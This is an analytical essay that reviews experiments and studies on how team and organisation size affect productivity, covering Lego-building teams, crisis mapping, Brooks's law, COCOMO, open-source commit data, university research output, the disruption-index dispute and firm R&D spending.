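In their first experiment, 267 students formed 67 teams, each of which had to copy a human figure made of 50 bricks. Only one member at a time could look at the original, and only during the planning stage, so teammates had to describe to each other what they had seen. Effort was measured in person-minutes, the assembly time multiplied by the number of people in the team. Pairs took an average of 36 person-minutes to assemble the figure, and teams of four took 53. Twenty teams had not finished after half an hour and were recorded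 as taking exactly that long, so the true averages are somewhat higher.

A second experiment used a set of 188 pieces, a picture that everyone could see and no time limit. The 12 pairs needed 72 person-minutes and the 14 teams of four needed 112, or 54% more. The larger teams still finished sooner, in about 28 minutes compared with 36. Doubling the team therefore made it 1.3 times as fast, which corresponds to a λ of about 0.38, compared with about 0.47 in the first experiment.

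These values are low, but they measure how quickly one team assembles one set. Suppose a company has four builders and two of the larger sets. If all four work on one set and then the other, they need about 56 minutes. If they split into pairs, they finish both in 36. A company that doubled its staff from two to four and kept them in pairs would double its output, so its λ would be 1. The experiment is therefore better evidence about how to divide people among projects than about how many to employ. Putting all four on one set makes sense only if somebody needs that set quickly.

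The same study tested whether people anticipate the loss. The researchers paid 178 students at another university for accurate guesses of how long the teams in the first experiment would take. These students expected teams of four to use 31% more person-minutes than pairs, but the actual difference was 45%. In the second experiment, 197 outsiders expected almost no difference. Before starting, the builders themselves expected 26% more, about half the true figure.

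When the outsiders explained their reasoning, 54% mentioned benefits of having more people and 38% mentioned drawbacks. Those who mentioned benefits tended to make larger errors. People seem to find it easier to picture four builders each making a part than to picture them discovering that the parts don't fit.

Staats and colleagues then checked the forecasts for 1,118 projects at a large software company, whose professional estimators had training and regular feedback. The teams ranged from 2 to 151 people, with a median of 12. For each additional member, teams underestimated the work by about 0.19 percentage points more, so a team with 18 more people would overrun its forecast by some 3.5 points more. This error is much smaller than the students'. The company didn't assign people at random, and some projects may have gained staff because they were already running late. The results were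 similar when the researchers left out people who joined near the end, but that only partly rules out this possibility.

Many people say that large teams are inefficient, and the students in these experiments partly agreed. But they allowed too little for this inefficiency when they made numerical estimates for a particular project. A manager planning to double a team would probably make the same mistake and promise to finish earlier than the team can.

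### Mapping a typhoon

*An Experimental Study of Team Size and Performance on a Complex Task* (Mao, Mason and colleagues, 2016) used crisis mapping, a task closer to finding something out than copying a model is. In crisis mapping, volunteers search social media for reports of damage after a disaster and place them on a map for relief agencies. The participants worked through 1,567 messages about a typhoon that struck the Philippines in 2012. They had to discard irrelevant messages, describe and locate each instance of damage, and check each other's entries.

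The researchers recruited 258 people online and assigned them at random to 47 teams. Eighteen people worked alone, and the rest worked in teams of 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32, with chat rooms but no appointed leader. Each team had an hour. Pay depended on how well the team did and how long each person was active, so people could lose money by doing nothing. The researchers scored accuracy from 0 to 1, and a team could score well only if it found many of the 49 confirmed events and reported few false ones.

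Larger teams scored higher, at least up to 32 people. Adding people appeared to help less and less, though the slowdown was not statistically significant. Many members of the larger teams complained afterwards that there were too many people to coordinate, and wrongly thought that a smaller team would have done better.

Members of the largest teams did put in about 30% less effort than people working alone, judging by the number and type of actions they took. Over the range from 1 to 32 people, that decline corresponds to a λ of about 0.9 for effort, close to the 0.86 from the shouting experiment. People in large teams also chose easier work. The share of their effort spent describing and locating events was about half that of people working alone, while the share spent discarding messages, which takes a single click, was about 1.5 times as large. A manager who counts only hours worked would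 miss this form of loafing.

But people in larger teams also worked together more on each event. To weigh the two effects, Mao and colleagues compared real teams with artificial ones made by pooling the reports of people who had worked alone. Up to about eight person-hours of work, the pooled reports were generally better than those of real teams, as expected if teamwork mainly causes loafing. Beyond that, they were worse than those of real teams. Real teams of 16 or more scored 0.54 on average, compared with 0.35 for pooled reports from the same number of people.

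The pooled reports covered more of the true events, but they also accumulated errors, because each person made different mistakes and nobody corrected them. Members of a real team could see an entry and fix it. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the independent workers, since an employer with sixteen of them would presumably ask one to check and merge the results. It also rests on only eight large teams, and on pools drawn from the same 18 people. Still, in this case the benefit of working together grew with group size and eventually outweighed the loss of effort.

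Collaboration helped here because people combined their work, the same step at which the Lego teams lost time. One difference is that a wrong entry on a map doesn't stop anyone else from working, so the team can correct it later, while a misplaced brick can hold up everyone who needs to build on it. Research contains both kinds of work, and how much efficiency a team loses by adding people probably depends on which kind is more common.

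### Harder problems

Abdullah Almaatouq and colleagues varied the difficulty of a problem in *Task complexity moderates group synergy* (2021). Participants had to assign students to dormitory rooms so that the students liked their rooms as much as possible, while obeying rules about who could live where. The researchers could make the problem harder by adding students, rooms and rules, without changing anything else about it.

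The 1,200 participants first solved puzzles alone. *Empirica*, a paper about the software that ran the experiment, says this stage measured each person's skill, social perceptiveness and style of thinking. The experimenters then randomly assigned people to work alone or in groups of three. Group members could move students around at the same time and discuss their choices by text. The experimenters compared each group with the same number of people working independently.

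On simple puzzles, the time groups lost to working together outweighed the benefits. The benefits began to outweigh the lost time at moderate complexity. On complex puzzles, groups were as fast as the fastest independent worker and more efficient than the most efficient one, measured by solution quality relative to time taken. Groups also tried more solutions and a wider range of them, though the best individuals still found better answers.

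The result is less favourable to groups when measured as output per researcher. If a group of three solves a puzzle as fast as its best member could alone, it has taken up the time of three people who might have solved three different puzzles. The group is the better choice if there is one important puzzle and nobody knows in advance who would be best at it. Labs often face problems like that, for instance when a main training run fails and hundreds of people are waiting for it.

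### Hours compared with years

All of these experiments lasted at most a few hours, and most of the groups were made up of people who had not worked together before. Longer acquaintance could reduce the losses. Ingham and colleagues wondered whether members of an established rowing crew would hold back less than students who had just met. The crisis-mapping experiment imitated the work of a volunteer organisation that began as one team in which everyone did everything. The organisation developed separate groups for monitoring news, finding locations and checking reports only over several deployments. Teams that have existed for an hour can't benefit much from such arrangements.

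Longer projects can also create problems that don't arise within an hour. A new Lego builder needs no training and leaves behind no half-finished work that others must understand. In a two-year project, people join, leave and forget why they made a decision. The largest team in any of these experiments had 32 members and no managers, so the experiments cannot test whether information degrades as it passes up a hierarchy, or whether senior staff interfere with work they don't understand.

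The tasks also differed from research because the experimenters knew what a good result looked like and could score it within minutes. A research team may spend a year on a method without knowing whether it can work, so having two groups attempt the same thing is not always a waste. Well-paid researchers may also have stronger reasons to keep trying than students shouting for course credit, but only studies of engineers and scientists in real jobs can test this.

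Random assignment makes these experiments good at identifying causes, but it also meant that the people in the large teams were on average as able as those in the small ones. The results therefore can't show how much a growing company loses if its later hires are weaker or the best engineers prefer small firms.

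## Records of software projects

Unlike the laboratory groups, many software projects last for years and have managers. Work on them also resembles daily work at an AI lab, where engineers share a codebase. If one engineer changes how the training program loads data, everyone else's experiments may run differently the next day.

### Brooks and OS/360

Frederick Brooks, in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), drew on his time managing OS/360, the operating system for IBM's System/360 computers. The project took about 5,000 person-years between 1963 and 1966, and at its peak employed more than 1,000 people, including clerks and machine operators. Brooks criticised measuring jobs in person-months, as if twelve people could always do in one month what three people do in four. He also stated what he called Brooks's law, which he admitted was an outrageous oversimplification: "Adding manpower to a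 late software project makes it later."

In his example, three programmers have four months to finish a job. The first quarter of the work takes them two months instead of one, so nine person-months of work remain with two months until the deadline. The manager adds two people. One of the original three spends a month training them, and only the other two make progress. That leaves seven person-months for five people, which takes another 1.4 months. The project finishes after 4.4 months, which is late, but sooner than the five months the original three would have needed.

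So training alone doesn't produce Brooks's law, even in his own example. He adds that the manager must divide the job among five people instead of three, which wastes some finished work, and that testing takes longer. These losses would have to use up another three person-months just to cancel the benefit of the new staff. They might, but a hypothetical example can't show how often. Brooks also mentions that more pairs of people must keep in touch as a team grows, and that debugging is sequential.

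In *Brooks’ Law Repealed?*, McConnell (1999) finds it absurd that newcomers would need a month of training on a project that is only two months old. He accepts that every project reaches a point where new staff do more harm than good, but thinks this happens later than Brooks's law implies. Managers often don't know how late they are. A team that expects to finish in three weeks sees no use for a newcomer, but if it then takes another six months, a newcomer would have had plenty of time to learn the job. When a project with extra staff finishes late, nobody knows when it would have finished without them.

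### Late additions and larger teams

Brooks's law is about adding people to a project that is already late. It doesn't imply that a team that is larger from the start achieves less. McConnell expects that starting a one-year project with five people instead of three would lower output per person but raise total output.

Brooks thought that big systems needed many people. He imagined ten excellent programmers, each seven times as productive as a mediocre one, and assumed that the small team's reduced need for communication would make them another seven times as productive. He estimated that they would still have needed ten years to build OS/360, which might have been obsolete by then. He liked Harlan Mills's compromise of dividing large projects into teams of about ten. In each team, one chief programmer designs and writes the code while the others test it, edit the documentation and build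 tools. On a project of 200 people, only about 20 chief programmers would then need to agree on the design.

The speed of growth may matter as well as the final size. In a magazine extract from the book, Brooks (1974) cites an estimate by Victor Vyssotsky of Bell Labs that a large project can grow by 30% a year, and that faster growth strains its informal structure. Fernando Corbató of MIT warned that a long project should expect to replace 20% of its people each year. By these figures, a project of 100 people would hire 50 in a year, and newcomers would make up 38% of its staff by the end of that year. If it then stopped growing, that share would drop to 20%, and output per person should partly recover even though the project was no smaller. A lab that has just doubled its staff may therefore look less efficient than it will be once the newcomers have settled in.

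The extract also has some early evidence on lasting differences. Joel Aron of IBM studied nine large systems, each with more than 25 programmers. Each programmer wrote about 10,000 instructions a year where the parts of the system interacted very little, and 1,500 where they interacted a lot. This fits the idea that losses depend on how many people rely on each other's work, but a program whose parts interact is also harder to write. Brooks had the same difficulty interpreting figures from Bell Labs, where each person produced about 600 words of code a year on control programs and 2,200 on language translators. He asked whether the control programs needed more people because they were complicated, or took more work because managers assigned more people to them.

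### Program size and effort

COCOMO, the Constructive Cost Model, is a method for estimating how much work a program will take. The engineer Barry Boehm published it in 1981 and later revised it as COCOMO II, using data on 161 projects, according to *Negative Results for Software Effort Estimation* (2016). Its core is the equation

effort = a × size^b

with effort in person-months and size in thousands of lines of code. In the basic 1981 version, b ranges from 1.05 to 1.20 depending on the type of project, as *Identifying the Importance of Software Reuse in COCOMO81, COCOMOII* (2009) sets out. For an average project in COCOMO II, a is 2.94 and b is about 1.10, according to Softstar Systems, whose software implements the model.

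An average program of 100,000 lines should therefore take 2.94 × 100^1.10, or about 465 person-months. One of 200,000 lines should take about 997, which is 2.14 times as much. Output per person-month falls by 7%, from 215 lines to 201.

This 7% applies to doubling the size of the program, not the size of the team. The effort equation gives the same 465 person-months whether 20 people work for 23 months or 40 people work for under 12. Larger programs usually have larger teams, so coordination may account for some of the extra effort. But effort can rise faster than program size even when nobody has to coordinate. Brooks cites an experiment in which programmers working alone took less than a quarter as long to write a program half the size, which implies an exponent above 2.

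COCOMO II also accounts for teamwork through its exponent, which depends on five ratings, including one for how well the team works together. By the values in *COCOMO Quick Reference*, changing this rating from very high to very low adds 0.044 to the exponent, which adds 22% to the effort for a program of 100,000 lines. Not all data give an exponent above 1. The reference page *COCOMO* reports that Walston and Felix obtained 0.91 from IBM projects, so larger programs there took less effort per line.

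### The open-source dispute

Researchers can study team size more directly in open-source projects, which publish their code and accept changes from both volunteers and paid developers. A project's history records who made each commit, or saved set of changes, and when.

Sornette, Maillart and Ghezzi (2014), in *How Much is the Whole Really More than the Sum of its Parts?*, split the histories of 164 projects into five-day periods and compared the number of commits in each period with the number of developers active in it. On average, the number of commits grew as the number of developers to the power 4/3. Twice as many developers made 2.5 times as many commits, or 26% more each.

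One proposed explanation for the higher output per developer in larger groups is that work prompts more work, for example when someone adds a feature and others fix its bugs or build on it. Another is that a few people contribute far more than everyone else, and a larger group is more likely to include one of them. If the second explanation is right, nobody becomes more productive by joining a larger group, and two groups of ten would produce as much as one group of twenty with the same members. A release deadline could also create the pattern, because more developers contribute that week and each of them works harder.

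Ingo Scholtes, Pavlin Mavrodiev and Frank Schweitzer reached the opposite conclusion in 2016. They studied 58 popular projects that each had more than 50 developers, and counted anyone who had committed in the previous 295 days as a team member. They measured output in commits and in characters changed. Their exponents, as quoted in Maillart and Sornette's critical reply, *Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* (2016), imply that when a team was twice as large, each developer who was active in a given week made 15% fewer commits and changed 22% fewer characters. Output per team member was about 40% lower in commits and 45% lower in characters changed.

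The gap between these two sets of figures comes from team members who did nothing in a given week. In a team twice as large, the share of active members was about 30% lower. Many open-source contributors fix one problem and then leave. Employees of an AI lab work every week, so the smaller losses, measured per active developer, are probably the better guide for a lab.

Murić, Abeliuk and colleagues (2019), in *Collaboration Drives Individual Productivity*, studied much smaller groups, of up to 20 people, in the first three months of 4.7 million projects on the code-hosting site GitHub. They counted pushes, which are uploads of one or more commits. Members made about 15 pushes each in groups of two and about 22 each in groups of ten. This gain faded in groups larger than about ten.

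Murić and colleagues also compared what the same person did in different projects, which rules out the explanation that larger groups attract busier people. Among groups of one to six, each additional collaborator was associated with about four more pushes per person. Among groups of 15 to 20, the figure was less than one. However, people chose how to split their time, so someone might do more on a livelier project by doing less elsewhere, which would gain an employer nothing. People who share code also need to upload it more often, whereas someone working alone can upload a week's work at once.

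| Study | Projects | Who counts as a member | Output measure | Output per person when the group doubles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sornette and colleagues | 164, with 5 to 1,678 contributors | Anyone active in the same 5 days | Commits | Up 26% |
| Scholtes and co-authors | 58, with more than 50 developers | Anyone active in the past 295 days | Commits, characters changed | Down 15–22% per active developer, 40–45% per member |
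| Murić and colleagues | 4.7 million, with up to 20 people analysed | Anyone active in the first 3 months | Pushes | Up 21% |
| Gote and colleagues | 201, with 2 to 1,711 developers | Anyone active in the same 42 weeks | Eight measures of code | Down 13–21% |

The last row comes from *Big Data = Big Insights?* (Gote, Mavrodiev and colleagues, 2022), which tried to explain the conflicting results. Scholtes and Schweitzer co-wrote it, so it was not a neutral assessment. A random sample of GitHub projects consists almost entirely of small teams, so the study drew similar numbers of projects from each range of team sizes. Output per person fell with team size on all eight measures.

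The headline estimate is a larger loss, of 22–30%, when a team doubles but each member still edits the code of the same number of colleagues and makes the same share of their edits to other people's code. The 13–21% estimate is probably more useful to a manager, because growing teams, at least up to about 50 people, usually give their members more colleagues to work with, and developers who edited more colleagues' code produced more. Some of that link may be automatic, since anyone who changes a lot of code will edit more people's work.

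Project size explains part of the disagreement. Of the 164 projects in the 2014 study, 134 had fewer than 50 developers, and Sornette and his co-authors found that the gains weakened above 30 or 40 developers. Maillart and Sornette concluded that both sides could be right, one about small groups and the other about large ones. But Gote and colleagues included small teams and found only weak signs that productivity rose with size among them. Two of their eight measures peaked at a team size above one, at 7 and 19 people, and these peaks disappeared once they accounted for collaboration patterns.

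The choice of projects and periods probably explains much of the remaining disagreement between the studies. Sornette and colleagues largely compared busy and quiet weeks within projects, while Gote and colleagues compared teams over most of a year and included only projects that had existed for at least 294 days and were still active. Murić and colleagues looked only at a project's first months, when many projects fail. A project that goes well attracts both helpers and work, which makes larger groups look more productive.

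For established projects, the evidence that each person writes less code in a larger team seems fairly good. In the two studies that found a decline, the losses per active developer correspond to a parallelisation exponent, λ, of about 0.65 to 0.8. As with the Lego builders, a company that adds separate projects instead of enlarging its teams could do better. Team size is also a poor predictor of any particular team's output per person. In the study by Gote and colleagues, size alone explained at most 11% of the variation, and some small teams produced thousands of times as much code per person as others.

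The way a team divides its work may matter more than its size. *Revisiting Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* (2024) describes research that found higher productivity in projects where a few developers did most of the work and the rest contributed occasionally. Mills had proposed a similar arrangement for paid programmers.

### From code to research results

None of these studies measured whether the code was useful. Gote and colleagues found that most of their eight measures agreed closely, but all eight measure the amount or complexity of code that people changed, so their agreement is little evidence of the code's value. They also cite research in which rankings of developers by commits only weakly matched team leaders' rankings. Maillart and Sornette give the example of a small but valuable change, a tiny edit that fixes a security hole. Similarly, a researcher in an AI lab might spend a month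 finding out that one number in the training program should be halved.

Counting code can also distort the comparison between small and large organisations. If two teams in a large lab unknowingly write the same tool, both sets of commits count as output, although the lab needed only one tool. If one team writes a tool that ten others use, the lab produces less code per person but probably more research. The first error overstates the productivity of large organisations and the second understates it, and the commit records don't show which error is bigger.

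The records also date from before AI agents wrote much of the code. An agent can produce a thousand lines in minutes, so the number of lines is now an even worse measure of what a person has contributed. Agents may also change the losses from team size. If one engineer with agents can look after a component that used to need five people, fewer people have to agree on each change. But if every engineer submits several times as much code, colleagues have more to review, and changes are more likely to conflict.

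## Research groups and teams of scientists

Commit records count code whether or not anybody uses it. Citations of scientific papers roughly indicate use, because researchers cite the work they build on. They also cite out of habit or to please colleagues, but citations make it possible to compare thousands of groups working on similar subjects.

### Output per head in Italian universities

Italian universities are unusually good places to study how a department's size affects its research. From 2004 to 2008, the state set professors' salaries by rank and seniority, the law fixed everyone's teaching load at 350 hours a year, and most government money depended on a university's size and activities. A large department therefore couldn't easily outbid a small one for talent or buy each researcher more equipment.

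In *Revisiting size effects in higher education research productivity*, Abramo, Cicero and D'Angelo (2012) compared about 39,500 scientists at 77 universities in 183 fields. They divided each paper's citations by the median for Italian papers from the same year and subject, so that biochemists gained no advantage over mycologists just from citing each other more. They then split the credit for each paper among its co-authors, added up the shares for a university's staff in each field, and divided the total by the number of those staff.

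In each field, they split the universities in half by size and, separately, by productivity. In organic chemistry, for example, 15 of the 24 larger units were in the more productive half, compared with 9 of the 24 smaller ones. They counted a pattern like this as a real link if chance would produce it less than 10% of the time.

Abramo and his co-authors set aside 59 fields in which the best or the least active scientists were concentrated in units of a particular size, because ability, rather than size, might explain any difference there. Of the other 124 fields, 18 showed increasing returns to size and 106 showed no significant link, which they interpret as constant returns. No field showed decreasing returns. With so many tests, about six of the 18 positive results could be due to chance.

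Sorting universities into halves is crude and would probably miss a moderate effect. If the parallelisation exponent, λ, were 0.9, a unit twice as large would get 7% less from each person. That loss would be hard to see among the differences between individuals, since 23% of the scientists produced 77% of the output. The screening may also have hidden benefits of size. Abramo and his co-authors identified the best scientists by their output, so if larger units made people more productive, those units would appear to have better people. Before the screening, 41 fields showed a positive link between size and productivity.

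The units were also small. An average field had 216 scientists, and the fields covered in detail had 35 to 48 universities each, so a typical unit probably had about five people. Most professors choose their own topics, so these five may not have worked as a team. The study therefore doesn't show whether a company of 5,000 gets less from each researcher than one of 500. It does suggest that researchers don't become less productive just because their employer has a few more people in the same specialty.

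### Critical mass

Earlier, each link between two people was a cost, because it took time away from research. Kenna and Berche (2018), in *Concentration versus dispersion of research resources*, treat links as a benefit. In their model, each person achieves something alone, and each pair of colleagues who exchange ideas achieves something extra. Nobody can stay in close contact with an unlimited number of people, so a group above a certain size, N_c, splits into subgroups and gains little from growing further. They describe this with two straight lines:

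quality per person = a₁ + b₁N, if N is at most N_c

quality per person = a₂ + b₂N, if N is at least N_c

Here N is the size of the group, and b₂ is small if N_c is large.

Suppose that a researcher working alone produces work of quality 1 and each link between two researchers adds 0.1. A group of five has 10 links and a total quality of 6, or 1.2 per person. A group of 25 has 300 links and a total quality of 55, or 2.2 per person. Over this range λ is about 1.4, so researchers make each other more productive. If 25 is the critical size, quality per person stays close to 2.2 in larger groups, and λ drops to about 1.

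Kenna and Berche tested the model on Britain's 2008 Research Assessment Exercise, in which expert panels graded university departments' research. A department's score was the percentage of its work in the top grade, plus three-sevenths of the percentage in the second grade and one-seventh of the percentage in the third. Physics departments averaged 35.9 out of a possible 100.

In physics, scores rose with group size up to about 25 people, give or take five, and then levelled off. The model also implies a lower critical mass of about 13, half that number, below which a group is vulnerable. Group size accounted for roughly half of the variation in physics scores. The result was less clear for computer science, the field closest to AI research, because three different critical sizes fitted the data about equally well. This may be because computer science is several subjects with different ways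 of working.

Kenna and Berche conclude that size matters more than the ability of individual researchers. However, British departments compete for staff, and the government used these same grades to distribute research money. A department with excellent researchers could therefore afford to hire more people, so quality may have led to size. *Principles of scientific research team formation and evolution* (Milojević, 2014) found signs of a similar process in astronomy. Its model, in which some teams gain members in proportion to their past productivity, reproduced 50 years of changes in team sizes.

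Italian universities had less freedom to grow in this way, and their larger units were usually no more productive per head. This suggests that hiring and funding explain much of the British pattern, although the British panels judged quality directly while the Italian study used citations. Neither study found that larger departments get less from each person.

### Measuring disruption

A group may keep up its output per head as it grows but produce a different kind of work. Wu, Wang and Evans (2019), in *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology*, looked for such a difference in more than 65 million papers, patents and software products from 1954 to 2014. They used an index of whether later researchers treat a paper as a new starting point or as an addition to earlier work:

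D = (n_i − n_j) ÷ (n_i + n_j + n_k)

- n_i is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references.
- n_j is the number that cite both the paper and at least one of its references.
- n_k is the number that cite at least one of its references but not the paper itself.

Suppose 60 later papers cite only the new paper, 20 cite it together with its references, and 120 cite only its references. Then D is (60 − 20) ÷ 200, or 0.2. If the 60 and the 20 swap places, D is −0.2. The index runs from −1 to 1, and Wu and his co-authors call papers with positive values disruptive and those with negative values developing.

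An earlier version, *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It* (Wu, Wang and Evans, 2017), analysed about 50 million works. As team size increased from one to fifty people, disruption fell by 70% for papers, 30% for patents and 50% for software. Solo authors were as likely as teams of five to write a paper in the top 5% by citations, but 72% more likely to write one in the top 5% by disruption. Teams of ten were 50% more likely than solo authors to write a highly cited paper, but rarely wrote a highly disruptive one. Larger teams also tended to build on newer and more popular work.

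The pattern held in 90% of disciplines. The consistent exceptions included engineering and computer and information technology. Researchers in these fields mainly publish at conferences, and the database left out conference papers. Much AI research also appears at conferences, so this evidence may not apply to it.

### The dispute over the index

The index is sensitive to the number of references in a paper. Suppose the paper with D = 0.2 had also cited a famous article, and that 600 other papers cite this article but nothing else in the example. Those 600 would count towards n_k, and D would drop to 40 ÷ 800, or 0.05, even though researchers used the paper in the same way.

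Reference lists have become much longer. *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli, 2024) reports that the average article in the journal *Nature* had 7 references in 1970 and 51 in 2020. The paper also compares 18,644 articles that the journal *PNAS* published in two formats, one of which allowed longer papers. Articles in the longer format had 39% more references and values of D closer to zero. The additional references explained the whole difference in D.

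Petersen and colleagues then analysed 7.8 million articles, allowing for the number of references and citations. Disruption now rose slightly with team size, but teams of 25 differed from teams of two by only 0.09 standard deviations. They point out that the 2019 study mostly compared percentile ranks. Since most papers have values of D very close to zero, a tiny difference in D can greatly change a paper's rank.

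Lin, Li and Wu (2025), in *Team Size and Its Negative Impact on the Disruption Index*, object that Petersen and his co-authors counted only the citations from a paper's first five years. Small teams' papers often attract attention later. When Lin and her co-authors analysed 676,831 papers from 2005, larger teams appeared more disruptive after five years but less disruptive after twenty.

Huang and Xie (2026), in *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*, randomly deleted references from papers by teams until their reference lists were as short as those of solo authors. Disruption then rose with team size, whether they counted citations for two years or for thirty. But this procedure seems to favour large teams, because only papers by teams lost references, and Huang and Xie acknowledge that deleting references raises D by itself. If a paper loses the reference it mainly builds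 on, later papers that cite both will appear to cite only the newer one.

Their own averages complicate the claim that larger teams cite more. Among papers from the 2000s, solo authors averaged 33 references and teams of four averaged 28. Only teams of ten or more averaged more than solo authors. Longer reference lists are therefore a less obvious explanation for differences in D among small teams, although the averages can hide a cluster of solo papers with very short lists, for which D is most sensitive.

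Huang and Xie also proposed a new index, which compares a paper with each of its references in turn and averages the results. It rises from 0.19 for solo authors to 0.25 for teams of ten or more. The new index ranks a random Nobel Prize-winning paper above a random ordinary one 98% of the time, compared with 73% for D.

Lin, Yang and Wu (2026), in *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science*, reply that this test shows whether an index recognises important papers, not whether it distinguishes disruptive papers from developing ones. Their example is a 1995 paper reporting a Bose–Einstein condensate, an exotic state of matter, made from sodium atoms soon after another group had made one from rubidium. The work won a Nobel Prize but clearly extended an earlier discovery. The paper's D is −0.55, while its score on the new index is +0.61.

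The new index gives famous papers high values almost automatically. Suppose 100 later papers cite a paper, and 40 cite one of its references. Even if all 40 also cite the paper itself, the comparison gives (60 − 40) ÷ 100, or 0.2. A reference with less than half as many citations as the paper cannot produce a negative value, and a famous paper usually has many such references.

Lin, Yang and Wu also compared papers with equal numbers of references. Among papers with 20, 30 or 40 references, those by teams were more likely than those by solo authors to have a D value in the lowest 5%. This is fairly good evidence that larger teams more often produce work that strongly develops earlier ideas, but it doesn't show that small teams produce more of the most disruptive papers.

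Another problem is that D is automatically 1 for any cited paper with no references recorded in the database. Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, found that 93% of a sample of such papers did have references. They argued that these missing references had created the impression that science was becoming less disruptive over time. Park, Leahey and Funk (2025), in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, replied that the decline remains without those records. Curry (2026), in *Meta Morsels 3*, described the dispute as not yet fully resolved. It concerns change over time, but similar errors could distort comparisons between teams if they are more common in papers by solo authors. Huang and Xie avoided most such errors by leaving out papers with fewer than five references.

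Even if the 2019 result is right, it doesn't show that large teams waste people. A lab may benefit more from extending a successful method than from starting a new line of research. D also doesn't measure how much work went into either, so it provides no estimate of λ.

### Flat and tall teams

Large teams also tend to have more hierarchy. In *Flat Teams Drive Scientific Innovation*, Xu, Wu and Evans (2022) studied team hierarchy using 89,575 statements in which a paper's authors described what each had contributed. They counted authors as leaders if they did work such as conceiving the study, supervising others or writing the paper. The L-ratio is the share of authors who were leaders, so a team of ten with four leaders has an L-ratio of 0.4. They called teams with a high L-ratio flat and those with a low one tall.

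Most papers have no such statements, so Xu and his co-authors trained a model to estimate the L-ratio for another 16.4 million papers. Flat teams combined more unusual ideas and had higher values of D. Tall teams received more citations in the first ten years, but flat teams received more after twenty. Leaders published more papers when they worked in tall teams, while supporting members published more in flat ones. The differences persisted when the same person moved between teams of the same size.

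Hierarchy could therefore explain part of what Wu and his co-authors attributed to size. If a team adds eight assistants but no leaders, its work may change because a smaller share of its members shape the ideas, rather than because the team is larger. It is unclear how much of the size effect hierarchy explains. The model that estimated the L-ratio used team size as an input, so the effects of hierarchy and size are hard to separate. The results on disruption are also subject to all the problems with D.

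The findings also depend on who counts as a leader. *Not Just Large* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Zhao and co-authors that counted only people who had conceived and designed the research as leaders. By that definition, flatter teams were less disruptive. Sharing supervision and writing may have different effects from having many people decide what to study.

Liu and colleagues examined 150,817 papers and classified teams as tall if fewer than half of their authors were leaders. Tall teams wrote 45% of papers from China, 40% from South Korea and 36% from Japan, compared with 20% from the United States. Differences in team size explain little of this gap. The average L-ratio was 0.197 lower in East Asia after adjusting for factors such as field and year, and 0.166 lower among teams of the same size.

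Either national attitudes to authority or the kinds of teams that the main funding agencies support could explain most of the remaining gap, but the two explanations are hard to tell apart with only fifteen countries. The study didn't test whether tall teams in East Asia produce less. It does show that teams of the same size can organise themselves very differently, so a growing lab may be able to keep some features of a small team by giving more people a say in the research.

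The two studies also disagree about how common hierarchy is. Xu and colleagues report average L-ratios of 0.43 for the journal *PLOS ONE* and 0.45 for *PNAS*. Liu and colleagues used many papers from the same journals and the same list of leading activities, but their figures imply an average above 0.5 outside East Asia. A gap this large suggests that the L-ratio depends heavily on how researchers interpret the contribution statements.

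### Crowded fields

A field can become harder to change even if its teams and employers stay the same size. Xu and his co-authors connect concerns about scientific stagnation with *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, a 2021 paper by Johan Chu and James Evans. Chu and Evans found that in large fields, the most-cited papers tend to keep their position for longer and new papers have more trouble joining them.

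One plausible reason is that when a field publishes ten times as many papers, its researchers can't read ten times as many, so they may rely more on famous ones. A good new idea could then go unnoticed. The same pattern could arise if the early papers in a field were the most important ones.

This evidence is about fields, not organisations or teams. A field can make many small improvements without replacing its classic works, so slow turnover among famous papers doesn't prove that researchers are finding less. It also doesn't measure how often researchers duplicate each other's work, which economists try to estimate from data on whole industries and economies.

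### Choice of project and shared credit

The size of a scientific team depends partly on the project. A mathematician can test an odd idea alone, while hundreds of people may have to agree before anyone builds a particle detector. The sociologist John Walsh told The Conversation that small teams take more risks because less money and fewer careers are at stake. If so, a large team might produce equally disruptive work from the same risky project, but would be less likely to take it on.

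To reduce this problem, Wu and his co-authors compared papers by the same scientist and adjusted for topic. Nearly two-thirds of the effect of team size remained. But a scientist may save speculative ideas for papers written alone and bring in colleagues once an approach has been shown to work. In that case, the stage of the research determines both the size of the team and how disruptive the paper is.

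Milojević found that productive teams attract new members, which could create a similar pattern. A team that grows because of an early success will probably continue the same line of work. Later researchers will then cite its new papers together with its old ones, which lowers D. Growth would appear to have made the team less original, even though the team grew because it had found something worth developing. Funding may also matter. The 2017 version of the study found that small teams were no more disruptive than large ones among papers from 2008 to 2012 that acknowledged support from major government agencies.

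Shared authorship makes output per person hard to interpret. Suppose five researchers each write two papers a year alone, or ten in total. They then start working together and write five papers a year, with all five names on each. Each person's output rises from two papers to five if every author gets full credit, but falls to one if they split the credit equally.

If five people write five papers together, splitting the credit gives the right total of five. Abramo and his co-authors split it for this reason, whereas Xu and his co-authors gave each person full credit for every paper. But five joint papers may contain more useful results than ten solo ones, and equal shares can misrepresent who did the work. A person may also work on several papers at once, so the number of authors doesn't show how many months of research a paper took. Without records of people's time, citation data can't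 show how much a team gained by adding its last member.

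## Firm size and the yield of research spending

Unlike citation data, company accounts show roughly what research cost. American regulators have required listed firms to disclose significant spending on research and development (R&D) since the 1970s, so economists can divide the number of a firm's patents or new products by its R&D spending.

*The Size of Firms and the Nature of Innovation*, a literature review by Clancy and Dyèvre, describes three regularities. R&D spending rises in proportion to sales, larger firms get fewer inventions per dollar, and their inventions are more often small improvements on what they already sell. Firms of different sizes also choose different projects and protect their results differently, so the lower number of inventions per dollar is not direct evidence that large organisations waste researchers.

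### Spending in proportion to sales

Bound, Cummins and colleagues (1984), in *Who Does R&D and Who Patents?*, collected the 1976 accounts of about 2,600 American manufacturers, 1,492 of which reported R&D. Among those that did, a firm with 10% higher sales spent on average 9.6% more on R&D. This figure rose with firm size, from about 7% at $1 million in sales to about 12% at $1 billion, so very small and very large firms spent a larger share of their sales on R&D than medium-sized ones.

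The 218 firms with sales above $1 billion accounted for 81% of the R&D in the sample. The think tank ITIF describes a similar division today in *America Needs Both Small and Large Firms* (2026), with small firms spending more relative to their size but large firms doing most of the country's business R&D.

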